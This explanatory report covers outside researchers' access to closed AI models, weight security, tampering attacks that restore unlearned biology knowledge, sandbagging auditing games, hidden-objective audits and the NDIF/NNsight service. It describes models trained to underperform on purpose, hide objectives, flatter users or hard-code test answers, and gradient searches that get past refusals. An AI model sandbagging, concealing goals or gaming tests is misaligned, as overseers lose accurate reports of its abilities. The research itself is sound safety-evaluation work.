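# Remote and structured access to AI models for outside researchers

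## What outside researchers need from a model they cannot hold

Remote access and structured access let people outside an AI company, such as academic researchers, auditors and government testing bodies, study one of its models without receiving a copy. They need these arrangements because the developers of most leading language models keep them on their own servers and offer the public only a chat page or an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's program send text to the model and get text back. Other developers publish "open-weight" models, which anyone can download and inspect. But closed models are more capable on average, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the evidence on AI risks. Safety researchers therefore often cannot get copies of the models they most want to examine.

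### Weights, and why companies guard them

Companies mainly hold back a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up. Anyone who copies the weights can run and alter the model. The model holder is the company, laboratory or state that keeps the weights and decides who may study them.

RAND (2024), an American policy research organisation, describes the weights as an AI company's "crown jewels", mostly because they are expensive to produce and cheap to use once stolen. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and anyone rebuilding either model would also need the data and the unpublished training methods. A thief with the file needs only the model's architecture (the layout of its layers, which the file may reveal) and computers to run it on, at an estimated half a cent or less per thousand word fragments. These are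 2024 prices, but the gap is so wide that the argument hardly depends on the exact figures.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives two reasons for securing weights, to prevent misuse and to protect intellectual property. Misuse is a concern because many safeguards are in the weights themselves. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that an adversary who has the weights could remove those safeguards and pass the model on. Once a copy is out, the original holder cannot recall it. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) covers secrets outside the weights, namely the techniques and design know-how behind a model, some of which can leak through a brief conversation or a screen that a visitor happens to see.

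The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. RAND counts at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about models from Meta and Mistral. Both can be right, since weights can leak without a break-in. The leaks are probably the more relevant precedent for anyone deciding whether to give researchers access.

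Outside researchers have good reasons to want more access than the chat page gives. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that the page's filters can hide what the model would do without them, and that query limits can keep an evaluator from collecting enough answers for sound statistics. Published documents do not fill the gap, because they rarely give the exact conditions of a company's own tests or show whether the company softened or withheld a bad result, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026). That paper accepts that many of the missing details are legitimately confidential, so it calls for auditors with secure access rather than general publication.

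### One prompt, step by step

Suppose a researcher sends a model the prompt "How do I pick a lock?" Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones ("computation" might become "com", "put" and "ation"), and turns each token into a list of numbers. The numbers then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer combines them with its own weights and passes the resulting numbers to the next. These intermediate numbers are called activations. They change with every prompt, while the weights stay the same.

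Out of the last layer comes a raw score for every token that could follow. These scores are the logits. A formula called the softmax turns each logit $z_i$ into a probability:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The temperature $T$ sets how much randomness the process allows. If only three tokens could open the answer, "Sorry" with a logit of 5, "First" with 3 and "It" with 1, their probabilities at $T = 1$ would be about 87%, 12% and 2%. The program draws one, adds it to the text and repeats the procedure for the next token.

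A researcher using a chat page will most likely read "Sorry" and conclude that the model refuses. If she can see the logits, she learns from a single query that about one answer in nine would open with "First" and quite possibly go on to give instructions. She also needs to know the temperature, because the share of "First" falls below 2% at $T = 0.5$ and rises to 24% at $T = 2$ with no change in the model.

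To compute gradients, the researcher picks a quantity, say the logit of "First", and the computer works backwards through the layers to find how much that quantity would change if each weight or activation changed slightly. She can use the gradients to search for a rewording of the prompt that gets past the refusal. She can also use them to adjust the weights a little at a time until the model reproduces a set of example answers. This is called fine-tuning when the model has already finished its main training.

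### Degrees of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) takes its terms for degrees of access from software testing. With black-box access, a researcher sends inputs and reads outputs without seeing the model's internals. Grey-box access adds something limited, such as the logits, some of the activations, or fine-tuning on the researcher's own data through an interface that the holder runs. White-box access lets the researcher read and change all activations, gradients and logits. The boundaries between these categories vary. Casper and colleagues count fine-tuning as white-box, as do Charnock and colleagues, who propose three access levels that combine these degrees with amounts of company information.

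Researchers can have white-box access to a model without possessing its weights. Casper and colleagues call access "de facto white-box" when a researcher can run any process on the model indirectly but cannot copy its parameters. According to their table of auditing techniques, such access allows everything else that full possession does, including gradient-based attacks and fine-tuning. If that holds up in practice, a model's holder could give researchers nearly everything they need while keeping the weights. But this is a claim about what is possible in principle, and Casper and colleagues call the design of a sufficiently comprehensive, flexible and secure interface an open area of research.

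They add a further category, "outside-the-box" access, for material about the model: source code, documentation, training data, deployment details such as logs, and the results of the company's internal tests. For instance, an auditor who learns that an unrepresentative group of people supplied the training examples knows which biases to look for first. So an access decision involves more than choosing a level between black-box and white-box access. *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance* (Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson, 2024) breaks the decision down into which part of a model a developer opens, what people may do with that part, and which people may do it.

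### From controlled release to research access

The phrase "structured access" comes from a debate among developers over whether to release new models openly or keep them private. In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) objected that this debate treats a model purely as information. A model is also a tool, and its developer can let others use the tool while keeping the information needed to rebuild it. His early example was OpenAI's GPT-3, which approved users reached through an API. He described two sets of controls. Use controls govern who may use the model and for what. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from escaping those rules by altering the model or building another.

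He argued that partial publication does not achieve the same thing. Researchers at Microsoft worried about offensive output from their chatbot DialoGPT, so they published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users could not generate text with it unless they found substitute code online, which gave them full use of the model.

Shevlane focused mainly on customers, but he also sketched a service for researchers. An outsider could upload a tool that automates an interpretability analysis (a study of how the model works inside), and the developer would run it and return the results. This is remote execution, meaning the researcher's code runs where the model is hosted. NDIF, a hosted research service for openly released models, now works similarly. Shevlane left open how deep such an analysis could go before its results helped someone recreate the model. He also addressed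 the complaint that the scheme leaves power with the developer, who decides who may examine its own product. He answered that governments could require a minimum of researcher access, or that independent bodies could set the standards. The technology itself guarantees neither, so the complaint still applies wherever no such rule exists.

In *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) studied what access researchers' methods require. They classified 66 AI safety papers and interviewed 12 researchers. Of the 37 papers from private firms, 26 relied on internal access to a model that the authors or their organisation had built. Only one of the 18 academic papers did, while ten used open models and five used an API. Bucknall and Trager started with publications from five AI organisations and added papers that cited them, so their sample probably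 overstates the share of insiders in the field. That alone would not explain the contrast between the two groups.

Different research areas turned out to need quite different things:

- Evaluation, which tests what a model can do and how safely it behaves, mostly needs automated sampling. Five of the six papers that relied on an API alone were evaluations.
- Alignment research tries to bring a model's behaviour into line with its users' preferences. Almost three quarters of these papers fine-tuned a model.
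- Robustness research, on how models stand up to attacks and unfamiliar inputs, leans on logits, gradients and fine-tuning.
- Interpretability has the heaviest requirements, since researchers must both read and change the internals. "You'd need everything," one interviewee said.

The interviewees disagreed about whether an interface could ever be enough for that last area. One thought that researchers could map where a computation happens inside a model without seeing the exact numbers. Another expected any such interface to reveal much of the architecture, including the number and sizes of the components.

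Seven of the 12, all academics, said that access influences which projects they pursue. Eight complained of missing information, and two cases from the literature show how such gaps can affect research. In one, a researcher based explanations on the assumption that a model had undergone reinforcement learning from human feedback (further training guided by people's judgements of its answers), and learned after publication that it had not. In the other, a team left out a comparison between two OpenAI model lines because they could not establish whether both had started from the same base. A few lines of documentation would have helped in both cases, whereas logits would not have.

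Bucknall and Trager recommended that developers build "research APIs" that offer logits, a choice of sampling methods, fine-tuning, families of related models, and continued access to old versions so that others can repeat an experiment. They also wanted researchers to know which model they were querying. Developers would give access to the more sensitive functions only to people who had earned more trust.

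### Two problems of trust

The model holder fears losing secrets. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) states that, resource limits aside, stronger access generally brings an auditor closer to being able to reproduce the system from scratch. Withholding the weights file does not remove this risk. Casper and colleagues note that a small subset of the weights would probably reveal little, but the products of weights and activations might allow someone to reconstruct the parameters.

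Outside researchers worry about being given a false or altered model. Work on commercial APIs describes this problem most precisely. A provider that advertises one model can serve a smaller model from the same family, a fine-tuned variant, a model from another family, or a "quantized" copy, whose weights are stored at lower precision to save money. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) lists all of these and notes that a provider may make the substitution unintentionally. *API-TAIL* (2026) considers partial substitution, in which the provider answers each request with the substitute with probability $\rho$ and with the real model otherwise. A researcher who sends $n$ prompts then has a $(1-\rho)^n$ chance of never receiving an answer from the substitute. If $\rho$ is 5% and the researcher sends 20 prompts, that chance is about 36%.

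These methods are of limited use to someone studying a closed model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) assumes that the auditor already has a faithful reference copy of the claimed model, so it covers open-weight models. An outsider studying a closed model has no such copy. Even if she is given the right model, her test results might mislead her. Casper and colleagues warn that developers who know the tests in advance can adjust the model's outputs on those cases without fixing the underlying flaw. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits, and an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest. They judge the top two levels not yet feasible, technically or organisationally.

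### Five properties of a trustworthy exchange

Work on data privacy provides a vocabulary that covers both fears. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) uses "structured transparency" for any system that enforces a desired flow of information: who should be able to know what, when, and what they can do with it. One of its examples is a researcher who wants the mean weight of newborns in a city. Suppose a hospital with records of 100 births will supply it.

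*Input privacy* means that the calculation runs without the researcher seeing the records. *Output privacy* means that she cannot infer the records from the answers. Input privacy does not guarantee output privacy. If the hospital reports a mean of 3,400 grams for all 100 babies and later a mean of 3,395 grams for 99 of them, she can subtract 336,105 from 340,000 and learn that the remaining baby weighed 3,895 grams. Differential privacy guards against this by adding measured noise to results so that they reveal little about any one person.

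*Input verification* gives her grounds to believe that the records are the hospital's real records and that no awkward cases were removed beforehand. *Output verification* gives her grounds to believe that the figure of 3,400 came from running her calculation on those records, correctly and in full. *Flow governance* concerns who can change the arrangement. If every further statistic needs the consent of both the hospital and a patients' group, neither can widen the flow alone.

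When the protected data is a model's weights instead of birth records, the two kinds of privacy address the holder's fear, and the two kinds of verification address the researcher's. Privacy can also matter to the researcher, because her test questions are an input too, and she may want to hide them from a company that could otherwise prepare the model for them.

Trask and colleagues stress that privacy and verification conflict, because people ordinarily check a document by reading it. Bringing in a trusted third party only adds another, better-informed party that someone must watch. Cryptographic tools can reduce the conflict. *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (2023), which applied the framework to AI, describes the benefit as letting small actors audit information they cannot access themselves. The difficulty for large models is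 still the computing load. Charnock and colleagues wrote in 2026 that such tools probably need to handle large computations more efficiently before anyone can rely on them at scale.

### Courts and states

A company and a researcher under the same courts can tolerate technical gaps because they sign a non-disclosure agreement, and either can sue if the other breaks it. Casper and colleagues point to American financial auditors, who see their clients' private records under confidentiality clauses, common professional standards and independence rules that government agencies enforce. A company that deceived a researcher with a doctored model would also risk a lawsuit and its reputation.

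Two rival states have no court that can compel them both. An inspector may carry secrets home to a government that wants them, and RAND already includes high-priority operations by nation-states among the threats that AI companies must consider. The holder is also more tempted to present a false model if a treaty depends on the result. States do accept inspectors in some fields. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to visit nuclear facilities. *AI Security Priorities* suggests that hardware that keeps custody of a model's weights could give international commitments a verifiable basis, but each state would then need a reason to trust the hardware.

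## What deeper access lets an evaluator find

Each step beyond the chat page requires a model holder to give up some secrecy and staff time, so it matters how much more an evaluator finds. Most of the evidence comes from experiments on open models, in which researchers suppress or plant something and then test which methods reveal it. Being allowed to train the model helps considerably, but being allowed to read its activations has so far helped less than one might expect.

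### The case against prompts alone

Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that black-box access cannot support a rigorous audit, partly because there are too many possible prompts to test. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{100}$ prompts of 20 tokens each, so an evaluator can try only those she has some reason to suspect. Other prompts might produce worse answers than any she sees. She also cannot tell whether the model refused a dangerous request or the company's filter blocked it, which matters if someone steals the weights and runs the model without the filter.

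In 2021, while lobbying the European Union on its draft AI Act, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to source code, such as input-output testing. Casper and colleagues call the claim unsubstantiated. Prompt-based tests do have advantages, though. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that their results show how the system would behave in practice, and that auditors can use them however the model works internally. The paper treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit.

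Evaluators seldom get much more than that minimum. As far as Casper and colleagues could tell from public information in January 2024, companies gave auditors black-box access and limited documentation in voluntary audits. Two years later, Brundage and colleagues still described black-box access as typical of third-party evaluations.

### Recovering suppressed knowledge

In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) compared prompts with methods that need deeper access, using the same models for both. They modified Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, with eight "unlearning" methods, which train a model to lose one body of knowledge while keeping the rest. The methods targeted knowledge of biology with dangerous uses, which the team measured with a multiple-choice test called WMDP-Bio. They saved eight versions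 of the model from each method and added one that other researchers had published, for a total of 65 models.

They then attacked each model in 11 ways. Five attacks searched for prompts that would bring the knowledge back. The other six tampered with the model itself by disturbing its activations, deleting some of its weights or fine-tuning it.

Their results for "representation rerouting", the unlearning method with the best overall score, show how much the two approaches can differ. The original model answered 70% of the questions correctly. After unlearning it answered 26% correctly, about the same as guessing. The best tampering attack brought the score back to 66%, but the best prompt attack raised it only to 28%, so an evaluator limited to prompts would wrongly conclude that the knowledge was gone.

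The better of two fine-tuning attacks matched or beat the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. The fine-tuning probably recovered biology knowledge that the models still had, rather than teaching it to them again. It used at most 128 examples and 16 updates to the weights, and for six of the eight methods a single update raised the score by more than 25 points. Only one method largely withstood fine-tuning, and its models could barely write fluent text.

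The public cannot fine-tune most closed models, so Che and colleagues also asked whether tampering predicts how well untried prompt attacks will work. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's model-testing body, supplied an attack that most of the team had not seen. Fine-tuning did at least as well as this attack on 60 of the 65 models. When they used four attacks to predict the worst result from prompts, including tampering attacks among the four modestly raised the correlation between prediction and outcome, from 0.77 to 0.83.

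So fine-tuning gives a cautious estimate, sometimes a very cautious one. For the rerouted model, it exceeded the best prompt attack by 38 points. The fine-tuning result is much more informative about what a thief with the weights could extract than about what a customer with a chat page could. *TamperBench* (2026) has since collected attacks of this kind into a common toolkit that other researchers can run on their own models.

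### Models that underperform on purpose

A model may also hide an ability by doing badly in tests, which researchers call sandbagging. Sandbagging would undermine any rule that ties safeguards to test results. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) set two teams against each other to see whether evaluators could catch it. The researchers came from UK AISI, Anthropic (which makes the Claude models) and FAR.AI, a research organisation.

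A red team prepared five models. Two were sandbaggers, meaning they scored at least ten percentage points worse on some test unless the prompt contained a hidden password. One, Cedar, imitated the mistakes of a much smaller model. The other, Oak, underperformed only on a set of hacking exercises. The other three models did not sandbag, but the red team had given two of them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to attract suspicion. A blue team received the weights of all five and had to identify the sandbaggers.

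In the first phase the blue team had 160 person-hours. It could read transcripts, vary the prompts and run probes (simple classifiers that look for signs of deception in the activations), but it could not train the models. It classified one of the five models correctly. It caught Oak, but it also suspected all three honest models and named Cedar, the other dishonest model, as "the only model that should be deployed". Relying on the probes would have led to somewhat better answers, but the team did not trust them enough.

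In the second phase, the team had 80 more hours and permission to fine-tune. Training Cedar on a single correct answer restored its full performance, which revealed that it had been sandbagging. The team also stopped suspecting one honest model, but it lost confidence that Oak was sandbagging, so its final score was two out of five, which Taylor and colleagues note is still worse than chance.

The improvement from one to two is weak evidence by itself, since the extra hours may have contributed. The result for fine-tuning is stronger. In every case where a model was sandbagging, fine-tuning on one worked example from the same test brought out its full ability. But this sometimes improved the honest models too, so a higher score does not prove that a model was sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend this training mainly as a way for developers to remove sandbagging before they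 measure a model's abilities.

### Finding a hidden objective

Auditors did better in an earlier game. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue high scores from its training process instead of what users wanted, and then to conceal this. Three of four human teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). But four teams are too few, and auditors differ too much in skill, for this result to show how much access mattered.

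In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, Anthropic tried to get round this by giving the same puzzle to AI agents, which can attempt it many times without remembering the answer. An agent with chat, interpretability tools and a search engine for the training data solved it in 13% of attempts. When many agents worked in parallel and pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42%. Anthropic reports that the interpretability tools and the training-data search were key to solving it. It also developed the agents on this puzzle, so they may do worse on others.

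Sheshadri and colleagues built a broader test. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, a larger open model from Meta. Each version had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and was trained further not to confess it. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, investigated every version 16 times with each set of tools. An investigation succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

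With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. Its best results came from three tools that need no view of the model's internals:

- making the model continue raw text outside the chat format (58.0%)
- having it write the user's next message instead of its own reply (53.2%)
- dictating the opening words of its answer (51.6%)

In each case, a helper model wrote a varied batch of prompts. When the agent had to write the prompts itself, the same techniques did no better than chat. Sheshadri and colleagues class all three as black-box tools, but an ordinary chat page offers none of them because they require control over the exact format of the prompt. A company could grant that control without exposing any activations, although it would also make refusals easier to get around.

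The tools that read or alter activations did worse. They helped most with models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker of two kinds of training against confession. With those models, the five tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. With the stronger kind of training, they lowered it by three to four points. Part of the problem was how the agent used them. One model cheated on programming problems by hard-coding the answers to the test cases, and a tool picked out features related to the format of competitive programming problems. But the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

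A more capable agent might have made the connection. However, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, found that even Claude Opus 4.8 made no better predictions with a transcript and one of three tools that read the model's activations than with the transcript alone. Each transcript showed a model doing something unexpected, such as making a coding mistake, and the agent had to predict whether a particular edit to the prompt would change that behaviour.

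Karvonen and colleagues caution that most of the behaviours were simple, and that anyone able to send prompts could have settled each question by trying the edit. They add that companies mostly use these tools where no such check exists. They still think the tools can be valuable, but regard claims about a behaviour's causes as only suggestive when based on tool output.

These findings seem to conflict with Anthropic's success with interpretability on the Marks game. One possible explanation is that auditors in that game could search the training data, which the *AuditBench* agent could not do. If so, part of that success came from "outside-the-box" access, meaning access to material about the model, rather than from access to its internals.

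### Open models as stand-ins

The tampering attacks, the sandbagging game and *AuditBench* all used open models. Che and colleagues, who worked only with versions of one model with 8 billion weights, warn that other models may behave differently. A frontier model might respond differently to the same methods, and it is hard to guess whether they would work better or worse. Fine-tuning a model to show one narrow behaviour leaves traces in its activations, which may make a planted behaviour easier to find than one that arose by itself. But the red team in the sandbagging game trained its models specifically to fool evaluators, so those models may have been harder to catch than one that learned to do so by accident.

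Outsiders cannot settle this on closed models, because they would need the access that is in dispute. Company staff could, but according to Karvonen and colleagues, most case studies in system cards (the reports companies publish about new models) do not compare the tools with simply reading the transcript. It is therefore generally unclear how much the tools added.

The objection about size is easier to answer. *TamperBench* puts the best open-weight models only several months behind closed ones, so researchers could repeat these experiments on much stronger models without any company's permission.

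### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues turned the general argument into a scale that companies and evaluators can use when they negotiate. It covers model access, information about the model, and time. In their reading, levels AL1 to AL3 correspond to three standards for "appropriate" access in the EU's 2025 General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which AI companies can sign.

| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
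|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Prompts and outputs, including raw reasoning text; versions from during training and without refusal training; safety filters on or off | AL1, plus fine-tuning on the evaluator's data, choice of sampling method, log-probabilities and filter responses | AL2, plus all activations, gradients and logits; fine-tuning towards a goal the evaluator defines; direct access to filters |
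| Information | Topics in the training data, system prompt, statements about internal tests, description of safeguards | AL1, plus tool configurations, sampling settings and detailed test methods | AL2, plus breakdown of the training data, full internal test reports and filter thresholds |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Standard in the Code | Best practice | State of the art | More innovative |
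| Suggested use | Minor updates, low-risk models | Significant jumps in capability | Step changes, or when release depends on the results |

A log-probability is the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to a token. Fine-tuning appears at both AL2 and AL3 because an evaluator can supply her own examples or go further and define what the training rewards.

The experiments suggest that the largest gain probably comes from moving from AL1 to AL2. AL2 already includes fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data, which did most to expose Cedar and to recover the suppressed biology. On the model side, AL3 mainly adds a full view of the internals, where the evidence is weakest. None of the three lists includes control over the prompt's exact format, which did best in *AuditBench*. Charnock and colleagues consider AL2 "clearly within reach" for companies today and the remaining security risks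 manageable. One of those risks is that log-probabilities can reveal details of a model's architecture.

Charnock and colleagues place AL3 beyond current practice partly because, when they wrote in January 2026, external evaluators had not piloted white-box access on closed models. This seems to have changed little by mid-2026, judging by the forum post *Model access for third-parties* and its comments. One commenter notes that METR, a non-profit evaluator, publicly described its access to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release as "railfree", meaning without the usual safeguards. Lifting safeguards is valuable, but it still counts as black-box access on their scale. Another commenter says outsiders need interfaces for fine-tuning and for model internals, among other things, to study models. A forum thread is thin evidence, and the same discussion suggests that evaluators do not always disclose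 the terms of their access, so a pilot could have happened without being made public.

### Time and staff

The EU Code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations. Charnock and colleagues report that UK AISI and the evaluation organisation Apollo Research had a week or less with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is at most a quarter of the Code's figure and falls short even of AL1.

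Charnock and colleagues expect evaluators with three weeks or less to find mostly obvious weaknesses, because they usually lack the time to design new tests or rerun failed ones. In the sandbagging game, the blue team had 240 person-hours, which is a week and a half to two weeks of full-time work for three or four people. It ran out of time before it could fine-tune any model on the hacking exercises, where Oak was sandbagging, and it never fine-tuned the honest model called Yew. Taylor and colleagues found afterwards that those runs would probably have exposed Oak and cleared Yew. Two more weeks might therefore have mattered as much as the permission to train, though it is easier to see in hindsight which runs were worth doing.

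Deeper access can make up for some of the missing time. In the earlier example of the lock-picking prompt, about 12% of answers opened with "First". An evaluator who can only sample answers, and who wants to know that share to within two percentage points with 95% confidence, needs roughly

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.12 \times 0.88}{0.02^2} \approx 1{,}000$$

answers. With log-probabilities she can read the figure from one query. This works only for the opening token, however, and she would still have to sample to learn what the rest of the answer contains.

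Additional documents lengthen an evaluation because somebody has to read them. Charnock and colleagues point out that substantial information is much less useful when an evaluation is short. Fine-tuning and interpretability also require people who know how to use them, and the *AuditBench* agent's trouble with its tools suggests that access can easily be wasted.

Long evaluations also burden the company, which has to assign staff to supervise them and may have to delay a release. If it keeps developing the model during the evaluation, the version the evaluators tested may differ noticeably from the one the public gets.

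## Running experiments inside a hosted model: NDIF and NNsight

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) is a research service that lets people read and change the internals of large AI models running in a remote data centre. Northeastern University in Boston develops it with funding from the US National Science Foundation (NSF). Researchers write their experiments with NNsight, a free software library from the same team. The service gives them much of what white-box access allows, but only for open-weight models. It therefore offers computing power and convenience without requiring companies to share confidential models.

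### The gap between released models and studied ones

The largest open models need more hardware than most universities have. Just loading a model with 530 billion weights takes about a terabyte of memory on GPUs (the chips that run most AI models), so a researcher has to split the model across several machines and adapt her experiment to run across them.

In *NNsight and NDIF*, presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2025, Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) tried to measure how far this holds research back. They started with the 411 works cited in a survey of interpretability research and dropped those that had no experiments, predated 2019 or used only closed, custom or unusual models, which left 184 papers. For each paper, they recorded the largest model studied and its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam on which guessing earns about 25%.

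Of the papers published since February 2023, 60.6% used models that score below 40%, although much better open models existed by then. The median newly released open model was 2.7 times as large as the median model in the research papers in 2019–2020, and 10.3 times as large by 2024.

The sample comes from one survey's reference list, and the team had to estimate some MMLU scores from model size. The cause of the gap is even less certain. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues suggest that engineering barriers may explain part of it, which seems plausible, but researchers may also choose small models because they are easier to understand or because earlier work used them.

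### From code to graph to result

Most researchers who work on a model's internals use PyTorch, an open-source toolkit for building neural networks. They attach "hooks", small functions that PyTorch calls when the computation reaches a chosen layer. This ties the experiment to the machine that holds the model. NNsight separates the two, so that the researcher writes the experiment on a laptop and a server runs it. In the version that Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues describe, the process has six steps:

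1. The researcher's computer downloads a skeleton of the model, with the names and shapes of its layers but none of the weights.
2. She opens a block of code and writes operations on the model's internal values as if she already had them. NNsight records these operations without running them. It can also try them on dummy values that have a shape but no content, which catches many mistakes early.
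3. The recorded operations form an "intervention graph", a map of which operation needs which value. NNsight writes the graph out as text and sends it to NDIF.
4. NDIF puts the request in a queue and passes it to the machines that hold the model. If the model is split over several GPUs, each of them receives the whole graph.
5. The server runs the model on her prompts. Whenever the computation reaches a layer that the graph refers to, the server carries out her operations there and continues with any values she has changed. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues call this interleaving.
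6. Her computer downloads the values that she marked with the command `.save()`. The server deletes every other value once no remaining operation needs it.

The mathematics behind the graph is short. The model's own computation is a graph $C = (V, A, E)$, in which $V$ is the set of values, $A$ the set of operations and $E$ the arrows between them. The experiment is a second graph $C' = (V', A', E')$, and two further sets of arrows connect it to the first:

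$$\mathcal{G} \subseteq V \times A' \qquad\qquad \mathcal{S} \subseteq V' \times A$$

The "getters" $\mathcal{G}$ carry values out of the model into the researcher's operations, and the "setters" $\mathcal{S}$ carry her results back into the model. The combined graph must not contain a loop. She can use a value from layer 5 to change layer 20 in the same run, but using a value from layer 20 to change layer 5 takes a second run, because layer 5 has already finished. NNsight lets her bundle several runs into one request, so values shared between runs can stay on the server.

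### Copying an activation from one prompt to another

One of the paper's code examples uses the small open model Llama-3.1-8B. The model completes the prompt "The Louvre is located in the city of" with "Paris". Suppose a researcher wants to know where in the model the information that settles this answer sits. She can run a second prompt alongside it, about the Colosseum, and copy a single activation across:

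```
prompt A = "The Colosseum is located in the city of"
prompt B = "The Louvre is located in the city of"

run A and B together on the remote model:
    at layer 5:
        x = activation at the last token of "Colosseum" in A
        put x in place of the activation at the last token of "Louvre" in B
    save the most likely next token for B
```

The layers after layer 5 use the swapped value, and the answer to the Louvre prompt changes from "Paris" to "Rome". The prompt still contains "Louvre", and the activations for its other tokens at layer 5 are unchanged, so the copied activation, a list of 4,096 numbers, must carry enough information to determine the city. If the answer had stayed "Paris", the information might have been somewhere else, or the model might already have copied it to other tokens by layer 5.

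Researchers call this technique activation patching. A single success is weak evidence about where a fact is located, since a copy made one layer earlier or later might work just as well. A proper study would repeat the swap at every layer and token position and over many pairs of landmarks. It would also include controls, such as copying from another prompt about the Eiffel Tower, which should leave the answer at "Paris". Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues include the example to show how the code works, not as a finding about the model.

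The same interface gives access to gradients and supports some kinds of training. In another code example, the server creates and trains a small add-on for a model with 70 billion weights, then sends back only the add-on's weights. Training access matters because fine-tuning was the most helpful kind of access in the sandbagging game and the tampering experiments.

### Sharing one loaded model

Anthropic's internal tool for similar work, Garçon, lets researchers attach arbitrary code to a running model. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues point out that sharing a model this way is unsafe, so each Garçon user needs a separate copy, which is expensive. NDIF loads each model once, and its users take turns.

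Several measures keep those users apart. The server attaches a researcher's operations to the model only during her run, so the next user finds the original model. Users work with a copy of the parameters and cannot alter the originals. They also need permission from the model's provider. NDIF enforces this indirectly, because NNsight has to fetch the skeleton from Hugging Face, the website where most developers publish open models and control who may download them.

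The graph also limits what a request can do, since it consists of recorded operations (NNsight covers all 217 of PyTorch's basic ones) rather than a free-standing program. However, the software has changed since the paper. The project's page for NNsight 0.8.4 describes the code block as ordinary Python that runs interleaved with the model, and it does not mention a graph. If the server now accepts more general code, the paper's argument does not establish that sharing is safe, because safety depends on whatever other barriers surround that code.

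The team simulated between 1 and 100 people requesting activations from Llama-3.1-8B at the same time. Because requests take turns, the median response time rose roughly linearly with the number of users, and individual waits became harder to predict. The team planned to let several users' prompts share a single run, which should shorten the waits.

NDIF's home page, *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI*, lists four example models: Llama-3.1-405B, gpt-oss-20B, gpt-j-6b and the image generator FLUX.1-Schnell. Users can also have other open models loaded on demand, including checkpoints (snapshots saved during training). The largest of the four dates from 2024, so the on-demand option probably matters most to people studying current open models.

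### How fast it is

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues compared NDIF with running NNsight on a computing cluster that the researcher has to herself. The task was activation patching on a batch of 32 sentences. These are their average times for two Llama models, in seconds:

| | Own cluster | NDIF |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the 8-billion-weight model | 6.0 | 0.5 |
| Preparing the 70-billion-weight model | 43.6 | 0.7 |
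| One patching run, 8 billion | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| One patching run, 70 billion | 2.0 | 2.4 |

NDIF saves the loading time because it already has the model in memory, but each run takes longer because the request and the results have to travel. The paper reports that remote execution is faster for models of about 3 billion weights and above, but its detailed figures show this only when loading time is included. In tests on another family of models, the patching step alone was slower on NDIF at every size, including the largest (2.7 seconds, against 1.9 without NDIF).

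For the 70-billion-weight model, NDIF starts about 43 seconds faster than a researcher's own cluster but takes about 0.4 seconds longer on each run. The cluster would catch up after roughly 115 separate runs, or later if the researcher bundled runs into one NDIF request. Most of the intended users have no such cluster, so the comparison has little practical relevance for them.

The team also tested Petals, a system in which volunteers each host some of a model's layers. The two services performed about equally when the user only wanted the model's ordinary output. NDIF was much faster at patching, because Petals has to send the activations to the user's computer, which changes them and sends them back, whereas NDIF changes them on the server.

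### Funding, hardware and users

The NSF supports the project under award IIS-2408455, and Open Philanthropy and other private funders have also supported several team members. The National Center for Supercomputing Applications at the University of Illinois provides the computing power. NDIF's *The Fabric* identifies the centre's cluster as Delta, with Nvidia H200 and A40 GPUs, while the paper and the NSF identify it as DeltaAI.

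Access is free, but the publicly funded hardware is for research and teaching by users with an American affiliation or collaborator. Anyone can use NNsight on their own machines. The Workbench website lets people run experiments without writing code.

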